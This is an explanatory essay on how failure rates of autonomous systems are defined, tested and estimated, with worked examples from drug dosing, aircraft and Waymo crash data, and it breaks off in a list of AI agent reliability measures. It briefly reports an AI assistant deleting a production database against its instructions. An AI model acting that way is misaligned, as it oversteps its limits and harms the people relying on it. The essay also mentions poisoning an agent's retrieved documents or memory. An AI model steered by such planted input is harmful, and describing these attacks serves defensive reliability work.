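# Statistical Reliability, Human Error and Trust in Autonomous Systems

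## Failure rates, faults, reliance and trust

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person approving each step. Examples include flight-control computers, driverless cars and software agents that edit a company's records. Engineers commonly express such a system's dependability as a failure rate, and regulators, buyers and users then decide whether that rate is low enough for their intended use. People build the system, run the tests and calculate the rate, and they can make mistakes in any of these tasks.

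A hypothetical hospital must decide whether to let a program set drug doses on infusion pumps without a pharmacist, who now approves every dose. The program's maker reports one failure in a million doses. If that figure is accurate and the hospital gives 2,000 doses a day, it has a roughly even chance of at least one failure in a year. Five hundred such hospitals would together see about one a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often pharmacists get doses wrong, what a failure does to a patient, and exactly what the maker counted.

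People now face the same decision about AI agents, language-model programs that plan and act through software tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, even leading agents were still unreliable enough to pose risks and hold back deployment in many settings.

### What "one in a million" counts

A failure is an event in which a system does not do what it is supposed to do, so the number of failures depends on the stated definition of what that is. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, count a run of a program as a failure whenever its outputs depart from the requirements, including when a correct answer arrives too late. A maker whose definition leaves out late answers, such as late doses, gets a lower failure count from the same program. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and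 Secure Computing*, add that a system can comply with its written specification and still fail, because the specification described the job badly. They accept that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one.

A fault is a defect in a system that produces a failure under the right conditions. If the dosing program mishandles body weights in pounds, the defect is there from the day of installation but has no effect until a nurse enters a weight in pounds. Even then, a later check may catch the wrong value before it reaches the pump.

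The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile or a task. The choice of unit can make frequent failures look rare. A digital flight-control system processes ten or more inputs a second, and at ten a second, one failure per million inputs would mean a failure about every 28 hours.

For equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails on a single occasion when it is needed. An overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. In another of its examples, an unprotected hazard kills one person about every 10 years. A protective function that fails on one demand in 80 cuts this risk by a factor of 80, to one death about every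 800 years.

Each of these figures depends on the system's operational profile, which is the mix of situations it encounters in use and how often each occurs. If one weight in a million arrives in pounds, the fault in the dosing program almost never causes a failure. In a hospital where one in twenty does, the same fault is dangerous. Musa and Ackerman therefore have testers choose test cases in proportion to the profile.

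Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. They add that a count of incidents can't be converted to a rate without a record of the amount of use. For example, nine overdoses could occur in ten thousand doses or in ten million.

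### Why software that never wears out has a failure rate

Bearings wear and capacitors dry out, and engineers can estimate how often such parts fail by watching many of them. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and stay until somebody removes them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that a program considered on its own is simply correct or incorrect, so a failure rate for it is meaningless. But a program in use receives inputs that vary unpredictably, and it produces a right or wrong answer to each one. Its failures therefore occur irregularly, much as hardware breakdowns do.

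If every input has the same probability p of causing a failure, and one failure does not change the probability of another (the assumption of independence), the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and n is 730,000, the number of doses in a year, the formula gives a 52% chance of at least one failure, which matches the hospital's roughly even odds. Real use can violate both conditions. For example, if a ward admits several similar patients in a row, the program receives similar inputs and its failures cluster.

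Faults also differ greatly in how much they add to the failure rate. Butler and Finelli reprint results from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who measured a program's failure rate after each repair. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.26% after the third. Three more repairs lowered the rate only to 0.08%. In that program, few inputs triggered the faults that survived longest.

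Language-model agents add another source of randomness because they can respond differently to the same input. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also point out that two agents can have the same average success rate even if one fails on particular, predictable tasks and the other could fail on any task. A hospital could send the first agent's known trouble cases to a pharmacist, but it would not know which of the second agent's doses to check.

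### Random and systematic faults

A random fault comes from wear or breakage, such as when a pump's motor burns out. A systematic fault comes from an error in specification, design or configuration, so every copy of the system has it. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but had to pay much more attention to systematic ones as systems became more complex.

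A spare pump protects the hospital well against a broken motor, because two motors seldom burn out in the same minute. But if the spare runs the same program, it will misread the same weight at the same moment, so it doesn't protect against that fault.

"Random" describes a fault's origin, not the pattern of its failures. Because inputs vary, a systematic fault can cause failures as irregular as those of a worn part, so a list of failure times may not be enough to tell which kind of fault caused them.

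The entry *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, classes lapses caused by inattention, stress or tiredness as random failures, whereas IEC lists human error under systematic failures. Both classifications have some merit. Nobody can predict when a tired nurse will press the wrong key on a pump, but a confusing keypad makes that slip more likely on every pump that has it.

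### Reliability and safety

Reliability is a system's ability to do its required job over a stated period and under stated conditions. Safety, which means not causing unacceptable harm, is a separate property, because a system can do its required job every time and cause harm by doing it.

Slides by Leveson (2019), a safety engineer at MIT, describe a case from the Boeing 787, whose lithium batteries caught fire. One module was meant to detect smoke in the battery bay and run the fans and ducts that would carry it overboard. Another unit monitored the battery's voltage and, when it dropped, shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, so the smoke could not leave the aircraft. The requirements were unsafe, but the software satisfied all of them, so a count of software failures against those requirements would have been zero.

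People, too, can be reliable but unsafe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that employees may consistently meet production targets while compromising safety. Conversely, a dosing program that stops and calls the pharmacist at the slightest doubt is unreliable at dosing but fairly safe, at least for patients who can wait.

Failure can be defined to include harm, so that the failure rate also covers safety, but this only helps with harms that somebody thought of in advance. The rate also gives every failure the same weight. One failure in a million doses is the same rate whether the failure is a fatal overdose or a dose given ten minutes late. Rabanser and colleagues criticize the usual tests of AI agents for this, because a formatting slip and a deleted file both count as one unsuccessful task. They cite an AI assistant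 from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against its instructions. In their own scoring, they leave safety out of the overall reliability average, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### Chance and ignorance

A single figure for a failure rate leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. Outcomes vary by chance, so even someone who knew the true rate exactly could not say what will happen tomorrow. People also usually don't know the true rate and have only an estimate from limited testing.

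Musa and Ackerman's worked example shows both kinds of uncertainty. Testers recorded 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time, repairing faults as they went. The best estimate of the failure rate at the end was 0.85 per hour, with 95% confidence limits of 0.47 and 1.47. The gap between the limits reflects ignorance of the true rate, and more testing would narrow it. Testing cannot remove the uncertainty about how many failures will occur in the next hour. Even if the rate were exactly 0.85 and nobody repaired anything further, there would be a 43% probability of no failures, 36% of one, and 21% of two or more.

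If the hospital's figure of one in a million comes from one failure the maker observed in a million doses, the standard 95% interval for the program's true failure rate runs from about one in 40 million to about one in 180,000. The figure is a fair summary of the count but only a rough estimate of the true rate.

Events sometimes indicate whether a bad result was due to chance or a wrong estimate. Models had predicted that the 787's batteries would have thermal problems once in 10 million flight hours, according to Leveson, but two overheated within two weeks in 2013. A fleet of a hundred aircraft flying round the clock would log fewer than 34,000 hours in that time. At the predicted rate, the probability of two or more such events in those hours is about six in a million, so a wrong prediction is a far better explanation than bad luck.

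### Reliance, trust and delegation

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform as needed. Trust is reliance plus a further element, such as an expectation of commitment or goodwill, though philosophers disagree about what that element is. To illustrate the difference, Durán and Pozzi (2025) note in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that it makes sense to feel betrayed by a friend who gives away a secret, but not by a car that will not start. Engineers often use "trust" in a sense closer to plain reliance. Avižienis and colleagues, for example, define it as "accepted dependence".

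Delegation is giving a system authority to act without a person approving each action. If a hospital's pharmacists read a dosing program's suggestions and follow most of them, the hospital already relies on the program. It delegates when it lets the program start an infusion pump without a pharmacist's approval. Any wrong dose that a pharmacist would have caught then reaches the patient.

### Where people enter the number

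People build and specify the system, they operate and supervise it, and they produce and report the evidence about it.

IEC reproduces a breakdown by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, sorted by primary cause. Specification accounted for 44%, changes after commissioning for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. About two thirds of the causes were therefore in place before the equipment entered service, which suggests that even careful operators often inherit faults. The sample is too small to fix the shares precisely, and it covers only systems that went wrong.

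The people who produce the evidence are easier to overlook. In Musa and Ackerman's procedure, someone has to define which failures are significant, write down the operational profile and set a target before testing can begin. During testing, someone has to log the running time between failures. After release, the failure rate depends on what customers report, and Musa and Ackerman advise suppliers to find ways of getting them to report minor failures as well as major ones. An error at any of these points changes the recorded failure rate without changing the system.

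The same misunderstanding can also affect both a program and its tests. If a designer doesn't consider that weights might be entered in pounds, the program will contain a fault. A tester who makes the same mistake will leave pounds out of the operational profile, so the tests will miss the fault and produce a low failure rate even though the program is dangerous.

People go wrong in different ways, which affects what a check can achieve. An error is a wrong action or an omission by someone who means no harm, such as a mistyped constant or a missed alarm. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish mistakes, which people make unknowingly, from bad decisions, which are deliberate but misjudged, such as giving up a safeguard to save money. They also include incompetence, in individuals and in whole organisations. A second reviewer has a fair chance of catching a mistyped constant.

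A miscalculation is a wrong estimate of risk made in good faith, for instance by assuming that two safeguards will never fail together. Checking the arithmetic will not reveal the error if the checker makes the same assumption. Finding it takes a different method, or experience from the field.

Someone who deceives knows the truth and conveys something else. The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues covers malicious faults, such as hidden code that a developer plants to do damage later. But it classifies defects in systems, so it doesn't cover a falsified test report, which changes what the reader believes about the program and leaves the program itself unchanged. More figures from the same source would help little, since the deceiver chooses which ones to release. The hospital would need dosing logs that the maker did not help select.

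## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

Suppose the hospital obtains dosing logs that the maker did not help select, and a pharmacist reviews them and finds no failures. The number of doses in the logs mainly determines how low a failure rate they can support. Supporting a very low rate often requires more doses than it is practical to collect.

### The zero-failure rule

A program that fails on each independent trial with probability p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When that probability is small, a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is below p. Testers first choose a confidence level C, usually 95%. They then accept the claim "the rate is at most p" after n failure-free trials if

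(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

At 95% confidence the right-hand side is 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the smallest n is about 3/p. The test must be long enough that a program exactly at the limit would fail about three times on average.

Supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand therefore takes 2,995 failure-free trials. The hospital's claim of one in a million takes about three million doses, or a little over four years at 2,000 doses a day. A claim of one in a billion takes three billion trials, or about 342,000 years if each trial is an hour of operation.

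Failures make the test longer. The number of trials required rises from 3/p with no failures to about 4.7/p with one and 6.3/p with two. Testers also have to fix the length in advance. Someone who plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then extends the run to about 4,740 gives the program a second chance to pass. A program that fails once in a thousand trials then has a 7.6% probability of passing instead of 5%. Repairing the program and starting again is worse if the repairs achieve nothing, because five such attempts have a 23% chance of producing at least one clean run.

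The zero-failure rule guarantees only that a program with a failure rate above p would pass at most 5% of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this "95% confidence" is radically different from a 95% probability that the rate is below p. If makers submit 100 programs, of which 10 never fail and 90 fail once in a thousand trials, all 10 good programs will pass the test of 2,995 trials, and so will four or five of the bad ones. Almost a third of the programs that pass will then be bad.

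### One failure in a billion

Engineers have traditionally asked for a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours for systems on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to demonstrate a probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours by testing. Such a system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

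Even this is a minimum, because one observed failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. Under the zero-failure rule, reaching 95% confidence takes three times as long, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system.

Testing takes less time if the system makes few decisions and a computer can test each one quickly. For a system that handles one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, Butler and Finelli estimate that testing for the same 10⁻⁹ failure rate would take 1.32 years. This doesn't help with fast systems such as flight controls, but it might help the hospital. Simulating three million doses at a tenth of a second each would take three and a half days, instead of four years of use.

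Somebody must still determine whether each of the three million answers is right. If a pharmacist has to do this, the computer's speed hardly matters. A second program could do it faster, but the test would then be only as reliable as that program. The simulated doses would also have to match the hospital's operational profile.

### Extrapolating from repairs

Reliability growth models are meant to predict a program's failure rate without lengthy testing of its latest version. Testers run the program until it fails, repair the fault, and run it again, recording how long each failure took to appear. Failures usually become rarer as repairs accumulate. The model fits a curve to this trend to predict the failure rate after the latest repair.

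Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate for the program from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment that still failed on 0.08% of inputs after its sixth repair. At ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours requires a rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches once testers have removed 23 faults. But testers can only remove a fault after it has caused a failure. According to the model, the 23rd fault causes one failure in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that fault alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These waits are shorter than the 1.14 million years needed for direct testing, but still far too long to be practical.

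This calculation favors the model because it assumes that the line stays straight over another eleven orders of magnitude, which the data already make doubtful. On the fitted line, each repair divides the failure rate by about four. The last three repairs divided the measured rate by only about 1.5 each, and after the sixth repair it was three times the fitted rate. Slower systems take less time to test, but still too long. For a system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real use, Butler and Finelli calculate between 19 and 66 years of testing.

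### What a clean record predicts

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took the user's point of view and asked how likely a system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. Their Bayesian calculation starts from a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before testing, and revises it using the test results.

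Suppose the system has a constant but unknown failure rate λ, and the assessor begins by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so a clean run of t hours makes high rates much less plausible than low ones. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible, the probability of surviving a further s hours is

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a program that has given the hospital only correct doses for a year has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of doing so for another year. For a 99% chance of another year without an error, the hospital would need 99 error-free years first. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over the next ten hours, t must be about 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different method.

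The result depends on which prior is used to represent ignorance. Statisticians often use a different uninformative prior, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates. It raises the chance of surviving another t hours from 50% to 71%. With either prior, a short record is not evidence of a very low rate.

### Using what is known before the test

Assessors usually know how the developers built the system, what their checks found, and how similar systems have performed. A standard Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge, but only if the assessor turns it into a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody knows enough to do this, so people tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. Zhao and colleagues object that such a curve adds unjustified assumptions. Many failures would outweigh those assumptions, but with no failures, or only one or two,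 the assumptions can determine the result.

Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less from the assessor. The first input is a target failure rate, ε, that the developers tried to reach. The second is the assessor's probability, θ, that they reached it. The assessor can base θ on how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out, after long use, to be free of safety faults. The last input is a floor, the lowest failure rate that current technology allows. It is above zero because even a car with perfect software can lose a tyre on the motorway.

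Infinitely many priors fit these three inputs, and the method picks whichever one gives the least support to the claim under test. If the test produced no failures, that prior has just two possibilities. With probability θ the system only just meets its target, and with probability 1 − θ it is only just worse than the claimed rate p. A system slightly worse than the claim is the hardest kind of bad system to expose, because it fails so seldom. After n failure-free trials, the probability that the claim is true is at least

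θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a 2016 calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Using the zero-failure rule, RAND calculated that a driverless car would need 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving round the clock at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the developers aimed for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded, 69 million miles without a death are enough. An assessor with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

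The confident assessor needs fewer test miles because nearly all of the final 95% confidence was there before testing began. Going from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. Covering 69 million miles without a death is weak evidence on its own, since a car slightly more dangerous than the average human driver would have a 47% chance of doing the same.

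That makes an overconfident prior dangerous. If the evidence behind the assessor's 90% justified only 50%, the conclusion after 69 million miles should be 68% instead of 95%. If it justified only 10%, the conclusion should be 19%. At a prior confidence of about 50%, the method requires roughly RAND's 275 million miles, and below that it requires more. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it uses the stated prior confidence, θ, as given, so a developer who exaggerates the quality of its checks gets a shorter test.

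In the same example, a single death during the test raises the requirement for the confident assessor from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because the least favourable prior changes. The new prior places the assessor's confidence in a car so safe that it would kill once in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is overwhelming evidence that the confidence was misplaced. This prior is allowed because the assessor said only that the car met the target, and a near-perfect car does meet it. Someone who could justify a narrower belief would get a less extreme answer.

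Developers also change their software during testing. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new version of a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe needs about 19 million further miles. One who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor's direct confidence in the target applied only to the old version.

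The least favourable prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below p, isn't the least favourable for another, such as what the average rate is. People who use the method without working through the mathematics may reuse a prior for the wrong question, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, always makes the result too optimistic.

### Driverless cars and injuries

RAND's figure of 275 million miles seemed far off in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven almost that distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

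The company publishes its 95% confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The counts in the table are reconstructed from the published percentages and differences. The table's intervals are calculated from those counts by the standard method for rare events, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
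|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance is a poor explanation for differences this large, such as three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A perfect record means little when human drivers would have had few crashes over the same miles. Waymo's June post *From the road* (2026) reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. An average human driver covering those miles would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

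The weaker part of the comparison is the benchmark. Waymo builds it from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It then weights the result towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For both its taxis and the benchmark, Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, regardless of fault. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles of all the vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

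Some of the adjustments rest on rough estimates. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo scales up the human injury figure using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, so leaving the correction out would be unfair to the company. But the estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily quantify the correction's uncertainty. The 79% to 85% range in the table therefore understates the uncertainty. Waymo applies no correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes its result look worse.

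In September Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is an estimated 1,024 expected crashes minus the 183 counted, assuming at least one injured person per crash. Without the reporting correction, it would be about 513. There were clearly fewer crashes than expected, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 841 people.

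The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old vehicles, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has examined the effect of vehicle age. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars of recent model years, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Another objection is that some Waymo cars travel empty between fares, with nobody inside to hurt. The company replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much as injuries.

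The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and the cities involved get hardly any snow. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The 82% figure applies to those roads and conditions.

The main independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its researchers took the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed with the federal road-safety regulator from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving themselves, over about 50 million miles.

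The company's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. With 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure. Crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

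The agreement on injuries is reassuring because the IIHS researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count. But their data end in 2024 and cover less than a fifth of the mileage behind the 2026 figures. The researchers also relied on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage. The institute concluded that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

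### Driverless cars and deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the same mileage supports a much weaker claim about them. At the 2013 national rate that RAND used, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, that would be only about the minimum the zero-failure rule requires.

Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. But its serious-injury category includes deaths and contains about three crashes, so between zero and three of those were fatal. The number of fatal crashes could rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out until it has the police report. The table covers each possibility, using the zero-failure rule extended to allow for failures.

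| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Lowest rate the record supports at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to support 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

The record does not yet support the claim that the cars are at least as safe as the 2013 average in any of these cases. With no fatal crashes, it falls short by less than four million miles. With three, the best estimate of the rate would be almost exactly the human average, and the true rate could be more than twice that. The comparison is rough because RAND's figure includes deaths on all American roads, including freeways, while the company counts its own vehicles in crashes on surface streets, whoever caused them. A proper local benchmark could shift the result in either direction, but it wouldn't raise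 the expected number of events from three to fifty.

Some prior knowledge could help here. Waymo describes a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Deaths have also probably fallen given the large drop in serious injuries, since many of the same crashes could have caused either.

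If there had been no fatal crashes, an assessor who began 90% confident in a hundredfold improvement could now claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 0.29 deaths per 100 million miles, about a quarter of the human average. But that starting assumption is hard to defend, because the company's own data show a roughly twentyfold improvement for serious injuries, and in its simulations the system avoided 82% of crashes in the responding role. If even one of the three serious crashes was fatal, the same assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles to claim that the system is as safe as human drivers.

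In June the company was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, and with no further fatal crashes, it would reach the 711 million miles in the last row of the table about two years later. It would drive those miles carrying paying passengers on public streets, so the public would bear the risk while evidence about deaths accumulated.

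## Why a measured failure rate may not hold in use

Waymo drove its 271 million miles in particular cities, with hardly any snow, using a series of software versions. A failure rate from such a record describes those conditions. It holds under other conditions only if the system meets the same mix of situations and is as likely to fail in each.

### A rate belongs to a mix of situations

A system's overall failure rate is a weighted average. If situation i makes up a fraction fᵢ of all demands, and the system fails in it with probability pᵢ, then

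overall rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ

Suppose the dosing program fails once in a million doses for adults, who receive 99% of the hospital's doses, and once in a thousand for newborns, who receive the other 1%. The overall rate is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At 2,000 doses a day, the hospital can expect about eight failures a year. If it then opens a neonatal unit and newborns come to receive 10% of the doses, the same program's failure rate rises about ninefold, to about 10⁻⁴, or 74 failures a year.

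Before the unit opened, newborns received 1% of the doses but suffered 91% of the failures. A test without newborns would have produced a failure rate of one in a million. That is 11 times too low for the old mix of patients and 100 times too low for the new one.

The maker could publish a separate failure rate for each group of patients and let every hospital apply its own mix, but each rate would need its own evidence. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a thousand newborn doses takes 2,995 newborn doses without a failure, and testers sampling from the original mix would need about 300,000 doses to get that many. Newborns also differ, so a unit that treats more premature babies could have a higher failure rate than one that treats mostly full-term babies.

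Insurers have a similar problem when a driverless-taxi company enters a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, three of which accounted for more than 90% of the miles. When a city has little data, actuaries usually take a weighted average of its crash rate and the rate for the whole group, giving the city's rate more weight as its mileage grows. In Jang's model that weight was between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each city's estimate came from outside the city.

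This averaging is reasonable if the cities are alike. But Jang argues that a new city isn't a draw from the same risk distribution as the old ones, because its road layout, pedestrian density and traffic signals may differ. Jang's method gives more weight to data from cities with similar streets, but the company would have to operate in about twelve cities before the data could show whether this helps.

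### New versions and changed conditions

A software update can change the failure probabilities pᵢ even when the mix of situations stays the same. The population of human drivers changes slowly, so insurers can use several years of claims to price a policy. Jang treats each release of driving software as a sudden change in the risk.

Evidence about the old version still counts for the parts that the update didn't change. If the maker of the dosing program corrects a label on a screen and can show that the code for calculating doses is the same, the old doses remain good evidence about the calculation. But retraining a neural network adjusts numerical weights that the network uses for many kinds of input, so an improvement on one kind can cause new failures on another. The assessor then needs a reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe, and the weaker that belief is, the more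 new testing the version needs, as in Zhao and colleagues' example.

Frequent software releases can leave little evidence about any one version. Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every eight weeks. Each version drives 32 million miles. If nobody dies in that distance, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that the version's death rate is at most 9.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than eight times the human rate of 1.09. The company's total mileage keeps growing, but the evidence for the current version never exceeds 32 million miles unless the company can justify counting miles driven by earlier versions.

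Pan and colleagues say that developers should document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. But users of AI agents don't control all of these changes. Alenezi (2026) notes in *From Determinism to Delegation* that the provider may update the underlying model, so an agent has no stable final state and needs permanent monitoring.

Conditions can also change while the system stays the same. Alenezi distinguishes data drift, which is a change in the inputs, from concept drift, which is a change in the right answer to the same input. The new neonatal unit is an example of data drift. Concept drift would occur if the hospital switched to a drug solution of twice the strength without updating the program, because volumes that had been correct would then be overdoses.

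### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The weighted average also treats the inputs as if chance selected them. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failures and then uses those.

Suppose an attacker has a copy of a program that fails on one input in a million, and tries random inputs at a tenth of a second each. After a million tries, which take about 28 hours, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the attacker can then make it fail every time by reusing an input that caused a failure. The failure rate of one in a million was correct for ordinary use, but such a low rate gives almost no protection against this attack. An attacker who knows how the program works could find a failure much sooner.

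Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions among the operating conditions that a reliability claim must describe. They cite work on attackers who steer an agent's later behavior by poisoning the documents it retrieves or by planting entries in its memory through ordinary queries. A random sample of honest users contains no such inputs, so a failure rate measured on it doesn't account for these attacks. For a system that people are likely to attack, it is more useful to measure how much time, skill and access a capable attacker needs to cause a failure.

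### Records that leave out the kind of failure

Records of real use may also not be detailed enough to support the conclusions assessors draw from them. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor checks each manoeuvre the main software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when the manoeuvre was safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss). They ask what an assessor can conclude from a log that records failures but not their type.

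Like Zhao and colleagues, they use conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 10 billion decisions, and believes that neither kind of failure is rarer than one in 10¹⁵. The assessor wants to reach 95% confidence in a weaker limit on the failure rate.

Not knowing a failure's type makes no difference until the monitor fails, but then it can greatly change how much more evidence an assessor needs. If one failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who doesn't know its type needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, while one who does needs about 10 trillion.

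Knowing which of the two errors a monitor made can increase the amount of testing required, because a monitor that meets the target might make one of them extremely rarely. If the log shows that error, it is strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet the target. If the log records only that a failure occurred, this evidence is hidden, and a calculation that looks cautious can be dangerously optimistic. If the assessor can't rule out that a monitor meeting the target would never make a certain kind of error, no amount of further testing can restore the confidence lost after one such error. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible breakdown of the recorded failures by type and using the lowest result.

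Such a log also contains estimates. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened without braking, so analysts have to reconstruct it, for instance in simulation. Salako and Muhammad leave errors in these reconstructions out of their calculation.

They do examine what happens if the decisions aren't independent. Road conditions persist, so even a poor monitor can go through a long easy stretch without failing. For an assessor who has some doubt about independence, a growing run of correct decisions first raises the guaranteed confidence and then lowers it, eventually towards zero. This is because, in the worst case, a very long run without failures is better evidence of an easy stretch than of a good monitor. An assessor who could show that the conditions had varied would have grounds for more confidence.

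### How consistently AI agents succeed

Because a language-model agent can respond differently to the same input, testers have to run each task several times.

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and used twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have similar results, actions and costs.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords the request.
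- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
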